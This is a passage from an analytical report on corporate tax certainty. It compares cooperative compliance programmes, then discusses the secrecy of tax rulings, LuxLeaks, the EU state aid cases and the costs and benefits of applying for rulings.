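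Suppose instead that the IRS regards $7 million of the spending as an improvement. It sets out its reasons, and the company replies in writing with its own facts and arguments. If they still disagree after 90 days and the issue is eligible, the company must take part in fast-track settlement, a form of mediation. If that fails, the company keeps its normal appeal rights. The IRS can then examine the disputed $7 million after the company files its return, while a partial acceptance letter covers the resolved issues. By then, both sides should at least know which facts and legal points are in dispute.

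CAP does not cover planned or incomplete transactions, so a company that wants certainty about one needs a private letter ruling or another existing procedure. Under CAP, the manufacturer therefore gets its answer before it files its return but after it has spent the money.

### Four programmes compared

| Programme | Entry conditions | What the company discloses | What the authority offers |
|---|---|---|---|
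| Dutch horizontal monitoring | Voluntary agreement; the company has a tax control framework or is building one | Positions with significant tax risk, including planned ones | A prompt view of the law, and supervision that takes account of the company's own controls |
| American CAP | Yearly application; at least $10 million in assets, audited accounts and few open tax years | Completed transactions and other issues above a set threshold | Ordinarily a resolution within 90 days of full disclosure, and a short review after filing |
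| HMRC's compliance managers and business risk reviews | No application; HMRC assigns a manager to each large business | Tax risks and how the company controls them | A named contact, and less scrutiny for low-risk businesses |
| OECD's International Compliance Assurance Programme (ICAP) | Voluntary; at least three tax authorities must take part | Country-by-country reports and documents on cross-border dealings | A joint risk assessment, but no binding decision on the law |

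The Dutch programme began in 2005 with 20 large companies. It covers planned transactions, so a company can learn the tax administration's view while it can still change the deal. The agreement between the company and the administration, called a covenant, does not change the law, and either side can take a disagreement to court.

CAP also dates from 2005, and its first pilot had 17 companies, according to the law firm Miller Canfield. The IRS closed the programme to new applicants for 2017 and reopened it to them for 2020. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports 123 participants for tax year 2024 and 119 for 2025. Of those 119, 39 were in the full process described above. Another 55, with few issues and a good record, had a lighter review. The other 25 were in the lightest phase, in which officials assess a package of documents and then check that a draft return matches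 it.

Far more than 119 American companies have assets of $10 million, so other conditions, or a lack of interest, must keep most of them out. The IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria*, for example, allow a new applicant no more than three tax years under examination, and officials must expect to finish with those years within 12 months of the start of its first CAP year. A company in a long dispute may therefore be unable to join, even if it has decided to be more open.

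HMRC engages with large companies without waiting for them to volunteer. *HMRC large business directorate sets benchmark for taxpayer engagement*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that the directorate covers about 2,000 groups that have British turnover of at least £200 million, have particularly complex tax affairs, or operate in a complex sector. Each group has a Customer Compliance Manager, who periodically reviews its business risk, including its systems, internal governance and approach to tax compliance. HMRC says that a company of any size can be low risk if it behaves well in all three areas.

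When HMRC's *Large Business compliance* (2017) invited views on changing the Business Risk Review, companies were rated either "low risk" or "non-low risk", so a company with one minor weakness could fall into the same category as an aggressive avoider. The review now has four ratings, from low to high. Alvarez & Marsal's *HMRC Business Risk Review (BRR+)* (2026) links these ratings to the level of scrutiny and the likelihood of enquiries. The ratings apply to the whole business, unlike the Australian zones, which apply to particular arrangements.

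The International Compliance Assurance Programme (ICAP) is for groups whose tax depends on several countries. If a group sells through subsidiaries in five countries, each country's tax authority may want to tax more of the profit. In ICAP, the authorities review the same documents together and assess the risk that the group's tax is wrong. RegFollower (2026) reports that Bulgaria became the 24th participating country in March 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the OECD considers four to eight countries the best number for one review.

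EY's *OECD publishes ICAP statistics* (2024) summarises the 20 cases completed between January 2018 and October 2023. On average, they took 61 weeks and involved five authorities. In 80% of the cases, the authorities found low risk in every main area or in all but one or two. Advance pricing agreements, which bind the authorities on prices between related companies, took an average of 39.6 months in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025). ICAP is much quicker, but its participants get only a view of the risk. EY reports that speakers at an OECD event said authorities respected low-risk outcomes in practice. This is encouraging, though the speakers were involved in the programme and so were not fully independent.

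### Evidence that the programmes work

In *When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?*, De Simone, Sansing and Seidman model a cooperative compliance programme in which the taxpayer and the tax authority remain adversaries. They find that both gain in many settings because the programme lowers the total of the authority's audit costs and the taxpayer's compliance costs. Taxpayers in the programme are less likely to claim weak positions, so the authority has less reason to look for such positions.

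Suppose that an ordinary audit costs the authority £300,000 and the company £500,000, while early discussion costs them £200,000 each. Together they save £400,000, even if they agree on the same tax that a court would have imposed. But if the company expected to keep £1 million from a weak claim that would otherwise go undetected, it would rather not take part.

The model therefore gives a reason to expect companies to self-select, and evidence from the United States supports this. In *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits*, Beck and Lisowsky (2014) studied the reserves that companies record in their accounts for tax they might owe if doubtful positions fail. They found that companies with moderate reserves were more likely to join CAP. A company with very small reserves has few doubts to settle, while one with very large reserves may not want to show the IRS the positions behind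 them.

Beck and Lisowsky also examined how participation affected the reserves. Reserves are a useful measure because companies have to report them, but a lower reserve can reflect less uncertainty without any saving for the company. The company may have released the reserve because the IRS accepted its position or because it conceded and paid the tax.

Paparcuri (2020), in a dissertation at Arizona State University, collected by hand the number of tax years that companies reported as still open with the IRS. Companies that disclosed taking part in CAP tended to have shorter conflicts. Some of that difference probably comes from the entry rules. A returning participant generally cannot have more than one filed return open, so it would have fewer open years than other companies even if CAP had no effect.

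Austria ran a pilot of horizontal monitoring and made a similar scheme permanent in 2019. *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms' Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management* (2021), from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, separates three possible benefits to companies: lower tax risk, better management of that risk and lower compliance costs. These benefits can conflict, because a company may have to buy new software and hire staff to improve its controls, which could give it more certainty but raise its costs.

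In the Netherlands, a committee chaired by the tax economist Leo Stevens reviewed horizontal monitoring in 2012. It supported the approach but could not show with figures that compliance had improved. The Dutch tax administration now has a way to study a related programme, in which tax advisers sign covenants covering the returns they prepare for smaller businesses. According to minutes published by the Dutch association of tax advisers, NOB (2026), officials distinguish three groups when sampling returns: people who file for themselves, ordinary advisers, and advisers with a covenant. They hope to sample 2025 corporation tax returns in 2027. Fewer errors in the covenant group would be encouraging, but those advisers may have had more careful clients from the start. Comparing the same clients before and after their adviser signed would be more informative.

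Official reviews of the other programmes have been mixed. The International Tax Review's *IRS says it is implementing plans to measure success* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits American agencies for Congress, criticised the IRS for not evaluating whether CAP met its goals. In Britain, the National Audit Office found in 2026 that HMRC's large business directorate had nearly doubled its compliance yield, the extra tax that HMRC attributes to its compliance work. The increase suggests that the directorate is good at finding or protecting tax, but it is weak evidence of cooperation. If companies stopped making weak claims, HMRC would have less tax to recover and the yield might fall.

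A tax authority with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers for several years. This would remove most of the selection bias, although some applicants would object to losing a place by chance.

### What a continuing relationship reveals about purpose

An official who has dealt with a company for years has evidence about its purposes that an application would probably leave out. In the battery company's case, a compliance manager who never sees the finance director's email about the tax saving may still know how the group financed its last five factories. If it issued shares for all five and borrowed only when a change in the law increased the tax saving from interest, the manager has reason to ask why. The manager can also check a year later whether the company did what it said.

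The company also has more reason to be frank than an applicant for a single ruling. If it misleads its compliance manager, it can expect harder questions about everything it does afterwards, while an applicant that leaves out an awkward document risks only that ruling.

Cooperative compliance still does not give a British company a binding answer about the purpose of a plan, and raising the plan early can attract attention. HMRC says that if a position is a significant risk because of its novelty or its "intended tax effect", it will bring in specialists and may use its information powers while events are still under way. A company with an unusual but honest plan may therefore hesitate to mention it early.

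Familiarity with a company can also mislead officials about the purpose of a deal. An official who likes the company may accept a weak explanation, and one who remembers an old avoidance scheme may be suspicious of an ordinary loan. Officials could guard against both errors by recording their reasons and citing the deal's documents.

### Unequal treatment and closeness to officials

Small companies cannot normally get this kind of attention. If a family firm and a multinational make the same doubtful claim for repairs, the multinational may have an answer within months, while the family firm may have to wait to see whether anyone opens an audit. HMRC can justify the expense of a dedicated official on the grounds that large businesses account for about two-fifths of the tax it collects. Large businesses also face more scrutiny. HMRC's *Customer compliance* states that around half of the largest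 businesses are under investigation at any one time. This justifies the extra staff but still leaves the family firm without an answer. The Dutch covenants with advisers help a little, because smaller businesses can benefit without having an official of their own.

The other common objection is that officials may grow too close to the companies they supervise. In 2010 HMRC settled a dispute with the bank Goldman Sachs without collecting interest of up to £20 million. A parliamentary committee strongly criticised HMRC's relations with large companies, and HMRC responded in 2012 by appointing a commissioner who oversees large settlements and has no part in managing the taxpayers' affairs. It also required three commissioners to approve the largest settlements. The High Court later held that the Goldman Sachs settlement was lawful.

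Thomas (2026), in *Large business compliance 2026*, reports that large businesses were generally positive about dealing with HMRC in its latest survey. Either good service or overly lenient officials could explain this.

In the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), separate IRS teams assess research credits, prices between related companies and cross-border transactions. Disagreements with the officials handling the company go to more senior managers, and companies have to reapply every year. A tax authority can also move officials to different companies every few years, but each time it loses some of the knowledge that makes the relationship useful.

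The relationship can also put pressure on the company. *The US Compliance Assurance Process* (De Widt et al., 2019) describes cooperative programmes as an attempt to move away from the traditional imbalance of power between authorities and taxpayers. Yet the IRS decides which issues to review and whom to readmit, and it lists "frequently filing claims or requesting appeals" as a sign that a company may be unsuitable. A company that saves $1 million a year through membership may give up an argument worth $600,000 that it would probably have won. The IRS could reduce that pressure by not counting appeals with a reasonable legal basis against a company.

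## Secret rulings, LuxLeaks and the state aid cases

When a multinational settles a doubtful position with the officials who supervise it, its competitors do not learn what those officials accepted. Private rulings and clearances have the same drawback. This secrecy matters most under an open-ended rule, because its meaning is worked out case by case. If officials decide a hundred cases and keep the answers private, only they and the advisers who applied know how the rule works in practice, a situation critics call secret law.

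### How private answers become secret law

Suppose an authority has privately told forty companies whether it would apply its GAAR to their plans to sell a building and rent it back. It objected to every lease longer than fifteen years. A large advisory firm that handled twenty-five of those applications can tell its next client to ask for fourteen years. A small firm with only the statute to read has to guess the limit. Neither firm's client can rely on another company's ruling, but the large firm's client knows how to get a favourable one.

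In the United States, the IRS published fewer than 3% of its rulings around 1970, according to Lederman's *Avoiding Scandals Through Tax Rulings Transparency* (2023). Large firms built private libraries of unpublished rulings and exchanged copies with each other. The IRS also kept an indexed file of rulings it might want to consult again. It called this its "precedent" file until 1967, when staff re-stamped more than 2,000 feet of shelved papers with the word "reference".

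A company could lose a great deal by not knowing about a competitor's ruling. In the early 1950s IBM and its main rival, Remington Rand, both paid a 10% excise tax on certain business machines. In 1955 the IRS told Remington Rand by telegram that the tax did not apply to its machines. IBM heard about this from its customers and urgently asked for the same ruling, but the IRS did not give it one. IBM sued for comparable treatment and won in 1965. Later courts confined that decision to its unusual facts.

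Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. In the 1960s the Treasury privately changed a ruling connected with the chemical company Du Pont. It put the cost of the change at about $56 million. Senator Albert Gore argued that officials would never have issued the new ruling if they had expected to publish it immediately.

### Section 6110 and published American rulings

In 1974 and 1975, two federal appeals courts held that letter rulings were not tax returns, so the IRS could not withhold them on that ground under the Freedom of Information Act. The publisher Tax Analysts and Advocates brought one case, and the other involved the trailer manufacturer Fruehauf. Congress responded in 1976 with section 6110 of the tax code, which opens written rulings to public inspection after the IRS removes names and other identifying details, trade secrets and confidential financial information.

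The same section bans citing another taxpayer's letter ruling as precedent. Congress's tax staff explained that without the ban, the IRS would have had to review each ruling much more thoroughly. But Treasury regulations count the published rulings among the authorities that can support a position on a tax return, which may protect the taxpayer from a penalty if the position fails. A ruling carries less weight as it ages.

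Lawyers also read them to see how the IRS's views are developing, particularly on new legislation that no court has interpreted. But they learn little about the economic substance doctrine this way, because the IRS refuses to rule on it.

In the 1990s a publisher sued for the release of advance pricing agreements. The IRS conceded in 1999 that they were rulings and planned to publish redacted versions, but companies complained to Congress, which quickly changed the law to keep them secret. These agreements could matter a great deal to companies. SmithKline Beecham got one for its ulcer drug Tagamet in 1993, but the IRS did not act on a request from its competitor Glaxo for a similar agreement on Zantac. The IRS and Glaxo argued over Glaxo's prices for fourteen years.

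### What LuxLeaks revealed

Luxembourg published none of its rulings, so outsiders learned what they contained only through a leak. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), Antoine Deltour, an auditor at the accounting firm PwC, copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, including 538 folders of tax rulings, in October 2010, the day before he left the firm. He later gave them to a French journalist, who used some in a television programme in 2012.

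On 5 November 2014, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a much larger set under the name LuxLeaks, with 548 documents issued to 340 multinational companies. A second set followed in December and showed that the other large accounting firms had obtained similar rulings for their clients. Jean-Claude Juncker, who had just become President of the European Commission, had been Luxembourg's finance minister or prime minister for most of the period. He survived a vote of no confidence in the European Parliament.

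Many of the rulings concerned companies that borrowed and lent money within a multinational group. The Luxembourg company received interest from one country and passed it on to another, and Luxembourg taxed only a small margin. Luxembourg's normal corporate tax rate of about 29% applied only to that margin, which Omri Marian, a law professor who studied the leaked rulings, found could be as low as 0.015625% of the amount financed.

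Suppose a group lends €2 billion through Luxembourg to a factory in a country that taxes profits at 25%. At 5% interest, the factory pays €100 million a year and deducts it, which saves €25 million in tax. At the lowest margin, Luxembourg taxes €312,500 of income and collects about €91,000. If the parent company's country treats what the parent receives as an exempt dividend, no country taxes the rest of the interest. Luxembourg gains a little revenue from business it would not otherwise have had, while the factory's country loses far more.

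The process also looked hurried. Marian examined 172 of the rulings and found that officials had approved about 40% of them on the day the application arrived. This does not prove that officials were careless, since the firms may have discussed the plans with them beforehand or used a structure that officials already knew. But an adviser who knew which structures would pass within a day had a great advantage over one who did not.

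### The Halet judgment

Raphaël Halet, another PwC employee, contacted the same journalist after the 2012 programme and gave him sixteen more documents, which were fourteen tax returns and two covering letters rather than rulings. A Luxembourg court convicted both men in 2016. The appeal court reduced Halet's sentence to a fine of €1,000, while Deltour eventually won recognition as a whistleblower. The appeal judges treated Halet less favourably partly because they thought his documents added little to what the public already knew.

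Halet took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2021. The Grand Chamber reheard the case and found in February 2023 that Luxembourg had violated his freedom of expression. Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*, reports that the judges split twelve to five. The majority thought the Luxembourg judges had taken too narrow a view of the public interest, because new documents can contribute to a debate that has already begun. It also faulted them for considering only the harm to PwC. The Grand Chamber also weighed the harm to PwC's clients and the breach of professional secrecy, but still found the public interest was greater.

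The court decides each claim on its circumstances, so the judgment does not create a general right to leak tax papers. But a company that wants its ruling kept secret still has to consider that someone may disclose it and that a court may protect that person.

### Exchange between tax authorities

After LuxLeaks, governments agreed to tell each other more about their rulings. Since 2017, EU tax authorities have had to exchange information every six months on rulings and advance pricing agreements that affect more than one country. They share the company's name, a summary of the ruling and, if the ruling states it, the transaction amount. Other EU authorities can then ask for the full text. If Luxembourg approves an unusually low margin on a loan to a French company, French officials should hear about it and can examine the French company's deductions.

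The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set a separate standard as part of its work against multinational tax avoidance. It covers six categories of ruling. The authority sends a summary only to countries connected with the transaction, and the summary does not have to state amounts. The standard leaves out pricing agreements between two or more governments, presumably because those governments have already negotiated with each other. In 2021, 99 of the 124 pricing agreements the United States signed were of this kind.

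The public sees nothing under either system. French officials can use the exchanged information to defend France's tax revenue, but a French company cannot find out what ruling its competitor obtained in Luxembourg.

Formal exchange may also encourage companies to seek less formal assurances. In 2021 several European newspapers and the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, reported that advisers in Luxembourg were sending officials "information letters" describing their clients' plans. Officials allegedly indicated informally whether they approved. The Luxembourg government denied this, saying its officials gave no informal or oral confirmations. The EU definition of a ruling is broad enough to cover non-binding communications, but an official who merely reads a letter and raises no objection leaves almost nothing to exchange.

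### Rulings as unlawful state aid

The European Commission, the EU's executive, challenged some of these rulings under competition law. EU governments may not normally subsidise selected companies in a way that distorts competition and affects trade between member countries. A tax reduction can be a subsidy, just like a cash grant. The Commission argued that a ruling was unlawful state aid if it let one company pay less tax than the country's normal rules required of comparable companies.

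This theory poses a serious risk to companies with rulings, because a national tax authority's promise does not protect them. If the Commission wins, the government must recover the unpaid tax with interest, going back up to ten years before the Commission first took action. A company normally cannot defend itself by saying it relied on the ruling in good faith, because EU law expects it to check whether the government notified the Commission of the aid.

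The Commission lost three of the four leading cases:

| Company and country | Aid alleged by the Commission | Final judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat, Luxembourg | €20 million to €30 million | Commission lost, November 2022 | It tested the ruling against its own pricing principle, not Luxembourg's law |
| Engie, Luxembourg | About €120 million | Commission lost, December 2023 | It misidentified Luxembourg's normal tax rules |
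| Amazon, Luxembourg | About €250 million | Commission lost, December 2023 | It relied on pricing standards without showing that they were part of Luxembourg's law |
| Apple, Ireland | Up to €13 billion | Commission won, September 2024 | The rulings left out profits that Irish law taxed |

Fiat and Amazon both had rulings on prices between related companies. The Commission compared those prices with what unrelated companies would have charged. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, did not object to that comparison in principle, but required the Commission to make it as national law prescribes. Otherwise, the Commission could in effect write tax rules for countries that have never agreed to common ones.

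The Apple case concerned an Irish rule that taxed foreign companies on the profits of their Irish branches. Two Apple subsidiaries had attributed most of their profits to head offices that were outside Ireland and had no employees or premises. One of the tax rulings at issue dated from 1991. The Court upheld the Commission's decision that the profits belonged to the Irish branches. Ireland, which had argued alongside Apple that it was not owed the money, received about €14 billion, including interest.

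### Engie and the abuse-of-law rule

The Engie case came closest to the question of whether an authority can clear avoidance in advance. Engie, a French energy group, had moved some gas and financing businesses between its Luxembourg companies. Luxembourg approved the tax treatment in rulings that PwC's *CJEU annuls EC decision that concluded Luxembourg tax rulings granted to Engie* dates to between 2008 and 2014. In simplified form, the arrangement worked as follows:

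1. A subsidiary acquired a business from its holding company and financed the purchase with a loan from within the group. It paid no interest, but would repay the loan by issuing shares whose value included nearly all the profits it had made in the meantime.
2. Each year the subsidiary deducted those profits as a cost of the loan. Bloomberg Tax's *European Court of Justice Issues Judgement on Luxembourgish State Aid to Engie* (2023) explains that Luxembourg instead taxed the subsidiaries on a margin based on their balance sheets.
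3. When the loan turned into shares, the holding company could receive the accumulated profits as exempt income from its shareholding.

If a subsidiary made €100 million and paid tax on €1 million of it, the other €99 million could therefore reach the holding company without any Luxembourg tax. Countries normally exempt a parent company's income from its subsidiary because the subsidiary has already paid tax on the profit, but here the subsidiary had paid tax on almost none of it.

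The Commission argued that Luxembourg's general aim was to tax all resident companies, and that the holding company's exemption should depend on the subsidiary having paid tax. It also argued that officials should have refused the rulings under Luxembourg's abuse-of-law rule. Like a GAAR, this rule lets the authority disregard an inappropriate legal route that a taxpayer has chosen only to save tax. The Commission pointed out that Engie could have financed the subsidiaries with ordinary shares or an ordinary loan, and saw no real reason apart from tax for doing otherwise.

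The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted the Commission's case in 2021. It thought the abuse-of-law question clear enough to decide without looking at how Luxembourg's officials usually applied the rule. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who gave the Court of Justice an independent opinion on the appeal, disagreed. She argued that only a ruling obviously wrong in the company's favour could count as state aid.

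The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision in December 2023. According to the press release *The European Commission's review of the tax rulings granted by Luxembourg* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), the wording of Luxembourg's exemption did not require the subsidiary to have paid tax. The Commission had to accept a government's reading of its own law if that reading was compatible with the text and the Commission had nothing to disprove it. The Commission could not replace the detailed rules with a general aim of taxing every company.

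On abuse of law, the Court held that the Commission should have shown that officials departed from their own practice in comparable transactions. It found that the Commission had not proved that Luxembourg treated Engie better than other companies, but it did not find that Engie's arrangement was free of abuse. An American court applying the economic substance doctrine, as in Liberty Global's case, would have asked instead whether the arrangement itself deserved the tax benefit.

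The Court's approach is reasonable for state aid law, which exists to prevent favouritism. An open-ended rule gives no fixed result to compare a ruling with, so the best evidence of favouritism is how officials treated similar cases. But this makes a country that rarely applies its abuse-of-law rule safer from a state aid challenge than one that applies it strictly and makes an exception. If officials had approved a hundred schemes like Engie's, those rulings would help to defend the next one.

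The evidence of that practice is also largely secret. The Commission can demand rulings from a government during an investigation, as it did after LuxLeaks, but the automatic exchange gives it only basic information, which it may not use to look for state aid. To prove the practice, it would have to collect many confidential rulings and show which were comparable. Even proof that officials treated every applicant alike would not show equal access, because a company whose advisers had never heard of the practice would not have known to apply.

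### Whether to publish

Lederman argues that governments should publish all letter rulings with identifying details removed, and should come as close to this as possible for pricing agreements. Other taxpayers could then see how officials interpret the law, and small advisers would not need a private collection of rulings. Publication would also discourage officials from giving a favoured company an answer they would be embarrassed to defend.

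The usual objection to publishing rulings is that companies would stop applying for them. Lederman answers with American figures. The IRS dealt with about 26,000 requests for rulings and technical advice in 1976 and more than 34,000 in 1983. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because over 16,000 of the 1976 requests were for permission to change an accounting period or method, and companies have much less reason to keep such changes secret than a planned merger. The number of letter rulings that she could find rose from 3,287 in 1977 to 5,782 in 1981, so publication did not end the programme, but nobody knows how many sensitive applications it discouraged.

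Readers may also be able to identify a company after its name is removed. Kentucky, which began publishing its rulings after losing a lawsuit, has only three car manufacturers, so readers could easily guess which one had asked about an assembly line. Officials there adjust the description in each case and show it to the taxpayer before release. Lederman suggests leaving out the industry if necessary. That would work for a question about a share sale, but a ruling on whether a nuclear plant's cooling system counts as equipment would be of little use to readers who did not know what the asset was.

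When Britain designed the Advance Tax Certainty Service, it had to decide whether to publish summaries of clearances. Most consultation respondents saw advantages in publication, though some warned that it would deter companies from applying. HM Treasury decided not to publish "at this time", because clearances could reveal commercially sensitive details. It will reconsider after the service's first year, and HMRC will update its guidance if applications show that a point needs explaining.

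The caution was understandable when the threshold was £1 billion, since the trade press may already have reported on every project that large. It is harder to justify now that the threshold is £300 million, because each project is harder to identify among a larger number. HMRC could also wait until a project is public and then publish only the legal question, the decisive facts and the answer. Updating the guidance could achieve something similar, but HMRC would choose which answers to reveal and might leave out those it regretted.

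Australia's experience suggests that publishing every ruling can cause problems. By 2010 its public register held about 80,000 edited private rulings, and an official review found that some were clearly wrong or out of date. Britain's service will produce far fewer clearances, so HMRC could realistically mark those that a later judgment or change of view had made out of date. Until HMRC publishes them, the advisers who handle several of the first applications will know more than anyone else outside HMRC about how sure officials need to be before they grant a clearance.

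## Who asks for rulings, what they cost and whether they reduce disputes

Companies use rulings less than the debate about them might suggest. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that the IRS issued only 1,436 private letter rulings in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981. That year, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 internal appeals against audit results. Some of those disputes probably depended on evidence that no ruling could have settled in advance. Still, the gap is large for a procedure that many tax scholars consider indispensable and more governments have adopted. In 1988, seven of the twenty OECD countries in one survey offered no rulings, but by 2005 only two of thirty offered none.

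### Who applies

Between 2002 and 2006 the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year, not counting routine requests to change an accounting method or period. Applicants withdrew about 320 of these each year.

Recent counts of ruling applications are scarce. The IRS estimates in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) that 3,956 respondents supply information under its current procedure. But that figure includes requests for determination letters, which apply settled law, and it is an estimate of paperwork, not a count of applications.

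Many applicants want to fix a past mistake. Small American companies can choose to become "S corporations", whose owners pay the tax on the profits, but they can lose that status if they file a form late or leave it incomplete. CPA Practice Advisor reports that such companies commonly request letter rulings to fix this, and that the accountants' institute AICPA has asked for a lower fee in simple cases. The total number of rulings therefore overstates the demand for certainty about future transactions.

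Larger companies have a strong reason to apply for a ruling when a mistake would be disastrous. In a spin-off, a company separates a division by giving its own shareholders the shares in that division, normally without immediate tax. If the deal fails the legal conditions, the company owes tax on its gain, and the shareholders owe tax on a dividend and may sue the managers. Givati treats spin-offs as an exception to the general reluctance to ask for rulings, along with some transactions by private foundations, where the manager can be personally liable for a tax. The IRS issued 123 rulings on these two subjects in 2007, about 9% of that year's total.

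### Givati's reasons for not asking

Fees and delay do not fully explain the low numbers. The IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987, and demand was already modest. Givati argues that applying usually weakens the taxpayer's position, for five reasons:

- The IRS audited only about 1% of individual and corporate returns in 2007, but it looks at every ruling request.
- It audited nearly all of the largest companies in some industries, but auditors miss things. An application points them to the doubtful item.
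- Specialists in the national office handle rulings, and they make fewer mistakes than local auditors. A taxpayer can keep the benefit of a mistake in its favour and appeal against the others, so it prefers the less expert official.
- The IRS publishes its rulings, so a generous answer may cost it revenue from other taxpayers. An auditor who accepts a return sets no such example.
- A taxpayer that has already completed a deal has more reason to fight for it in court.

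The last reason is that a taxpayer who has already completed a deal may be willing to defend it in court, and the IRS may give way if it fears that the case would produce a bad precedent. Givati illustrates this with a deal that earns $100,000 before tax. A court has an 80% chance of setting the tax at $80,000 and a 20% chance of setting it at $20,000, so the expected tax is $68,000 and the expected profit is $32,000. The taxpayer could instead make $40,000 after tax from a different deal. If the IRS rules against the first deal beforehand, the taxpayer switches to the second and there is no court case. But if the taxpayer has already completed the first deal, it will challenge an adverse audit, because the expected $32,000 is more than the $20,000 it would keep by conceding.

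Givati also finds two advantages in requesting a ruling. The applicant avoids penalties, and it can in effect threaten to abandon a deal that would bring in some tax, which may persuade the IRS to rule in its favour.

The points about inspection and detection are convincing because they assume only that officials have limited time. The argument about commitment depends on further assumptions, including that the IRS weighs the revenue effect of each precedent and that the taxpayer's facts are unusually attractive to a judge. Givati infers these motives from theory and does not test how much each contributes to the low numbers.

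His view that penalties seldom matter is less convincing now, because it depended on the reasonable cause defence, which companies can no longer use when a transaction fails the economic substance test.

### When an application is worth its cost

Suppose a company will go ahead with a deal whether or not the IRS objects. Let T be the tax at stake, F the penalty, p the chance that the IRS would object if it looked, and a the chance that an audit finds the issue. If the company does not ask for a ruling, it pays T and F only when an audit finds the issue and the IRS objects, so its expected cost is a × p × (T + F). If it asks, it pays T whenever the answer is unfavourable, so its expected cost is p × T plus the ruling fee.

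With T at $10 million, F at $3 million, p at 40% and a at 20%, the company's expected cost is $1.04 million if it doesn't ask for a ruling and $4 million plus the fee if it does. It would therefore need a subsidy of almost $3 million to be willing to apply.

Ignoring the fee, asking is worthwhile only if a is greater than T ÷ (T + F), which is 10/13, or about 77%. The chance of an objection does not affect this threshold because it multiplies both costs equally. Companies with strong and weak cases therefore face the same threshold, provided they would go ahead and would not contest an objection. Raising the penalty to 40% of the tax lowers the threshold only to 71%.

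The result changes if the company can still respond to a refusal. Suppose the deal is worth $6 million to the company if the IRS accepts the tax treatment. The company would cancel it after an unfavourable answer, losing $6 million instead of paying $10 million. Or suppose it could remove the doubtful feature for $1 million and proceed safely. The general rule is to compare the cheapest response to a refusal with the tax and penalty that would follow a failed audit:

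| Cheapest response to a refusal | Expected cost of asking, before the fee | Chance of detection above which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and pay the $10 million | $4 million | 77% |
| Cancel a deal worth $6 million | $2.4 million | 46% |
| Redesign the deal for $1 million | $0.4 million | 8% |

In the last case, asking for a ruling is cheaper than the $1.04 million expected cost of not asking. It is also cheaper than redesigning the deal at once, because the company spends the $1 million only if the IRS objects. However, the IRS does not rule on alternative plans, so the company has to submit one design and hope there is time to change it if the IRS objects.

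### Risk aversion and lenders

Whether a cautious company asks for a ruling depends on what it could do with the answer. If it would go ahead with the deal anyway, it faces a 40% chance of paying $10 million if it asks and an 8% chance of losing $13 million if it doesn't. It would prefer to ask only if it regarded losing $13 million as more than five times as bad as losing $10 million, which might be true if it could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. Risk aversion favours asking much more strongly if the company can redesign the deal, because the worst outcome of asking is then a cost of $1 million plus the fee.

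Lenders can also give a company reason to seek a ruling. Suppose a bank would charge a quarter of a percentage point less on a $200 million loan once the tax position was certain, whichever way the IRS answered. Over ten years, the company would save $5 million in interest before discounting, which is more than the extra cost of asking. If the deal depended on the loan and the bank would not lend without a favourable ruling, the company would have to ask for one even if an audit was unlikely. Lenders' desire for certainty probably explains much of the interest in Britain's new service for large projects.

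Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2015) reach a similar conclusion in *Boon or Bane?*, using a formal model of an investor who cares only about expected profit. In the model, a ruling is worth paying for only if it could change the investment decision. If a factory would be profitable under either depreciation method, the company building it would pay nothing to learn which one applies. If the company might also escape an audit, a ruling has negative value.

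Their model also predicts heavy demand for rulings on deals that make sense only if the tax treatment succeeds. They give the example of the financing structures revealed by LuxLeaks, in which investing in Luxembourg usually offered no economic benefit apart from the tax treatment. A wind farm can also depend on a tax credit, so an application does not by itself suggest avoidance. But officials who run a ruling service should expect a disproportionate number of such deals, whose purpose is the hardest to judge.

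A company with a doubtful purpose has another reason not to ask for a ruling, because a full application would disclose evidence of that purpose that an auditor might never find. The American figures therefore suggest that the British government may have overestimated how many such companies would seek clearance under its general anti-abuse rule.

### Fees and preparation

The standard fee for an American letter ruling was $10,000 in 2007. According to RSM, it is now $43,700, though certain small organisations pay $3,450 or $9,775, and most requests for extra time to make a tax election cost $14,500. Diller and colleagues reported fees of €1,500 to €20,000 in Austria and €35 to almost €110,000 in Germany, where the fee depends on the amount in dispute. Fewer than half of the OECD countries charged a fee.

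Preparing a ruling request can cost as much as the fee. The IRS estimates an average of 80 hours for each respondent, with a range of 1 to 200. At an illustrative $600 an hour, 80 hours would cost $48,000. Some of this work would be research the company needed anyway, so the additional cost could be lower.

Adding both sums to the cost of asking raises the threshold in the $10 million example only from 77% to about 79%. They matter far more when just $100,000 is at stake. With a penalty of $30,000 and the same 40% chance of an objection, not asking would cost an expected $52,000 even if an audit were certain. Asking would cost $40,000 in expected tax plus the $43,700 fee. A business that had to pay the full fee and intended to go ahead regardless would therefore never apply.

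The IRS does not normally refund the fee, though it may if it declines to rule, depending on how much time its staff have spent. Applicants can reduce the risk of wasting money by asking for a conference before they submit a request, but they have to identify themselves and intend to apply. If they then decide not to apply, the IRS may report the discussion and its view of the issues to the officials who examine their returns, so the conference itself can draw attention to a doubtful position.

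### Advance pricing agreements

Advance pricing agreements cost more and take longer than rulings. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1* (2026) sets fees of $121,600 for a new agreement, $65,900 for a renewal and $57,500 for a small case. The standard fee was $50,000 when Givati wrote. The median wait for an American agreement was 28 months in 2006, and the OECD's average for 2024 was 39.6 months. These figures cover different countries and use different measures, so they do not prove that the process has slowed, but both exceed two years. Most of a five-year agreement's term may have passed before the authorities sign it.

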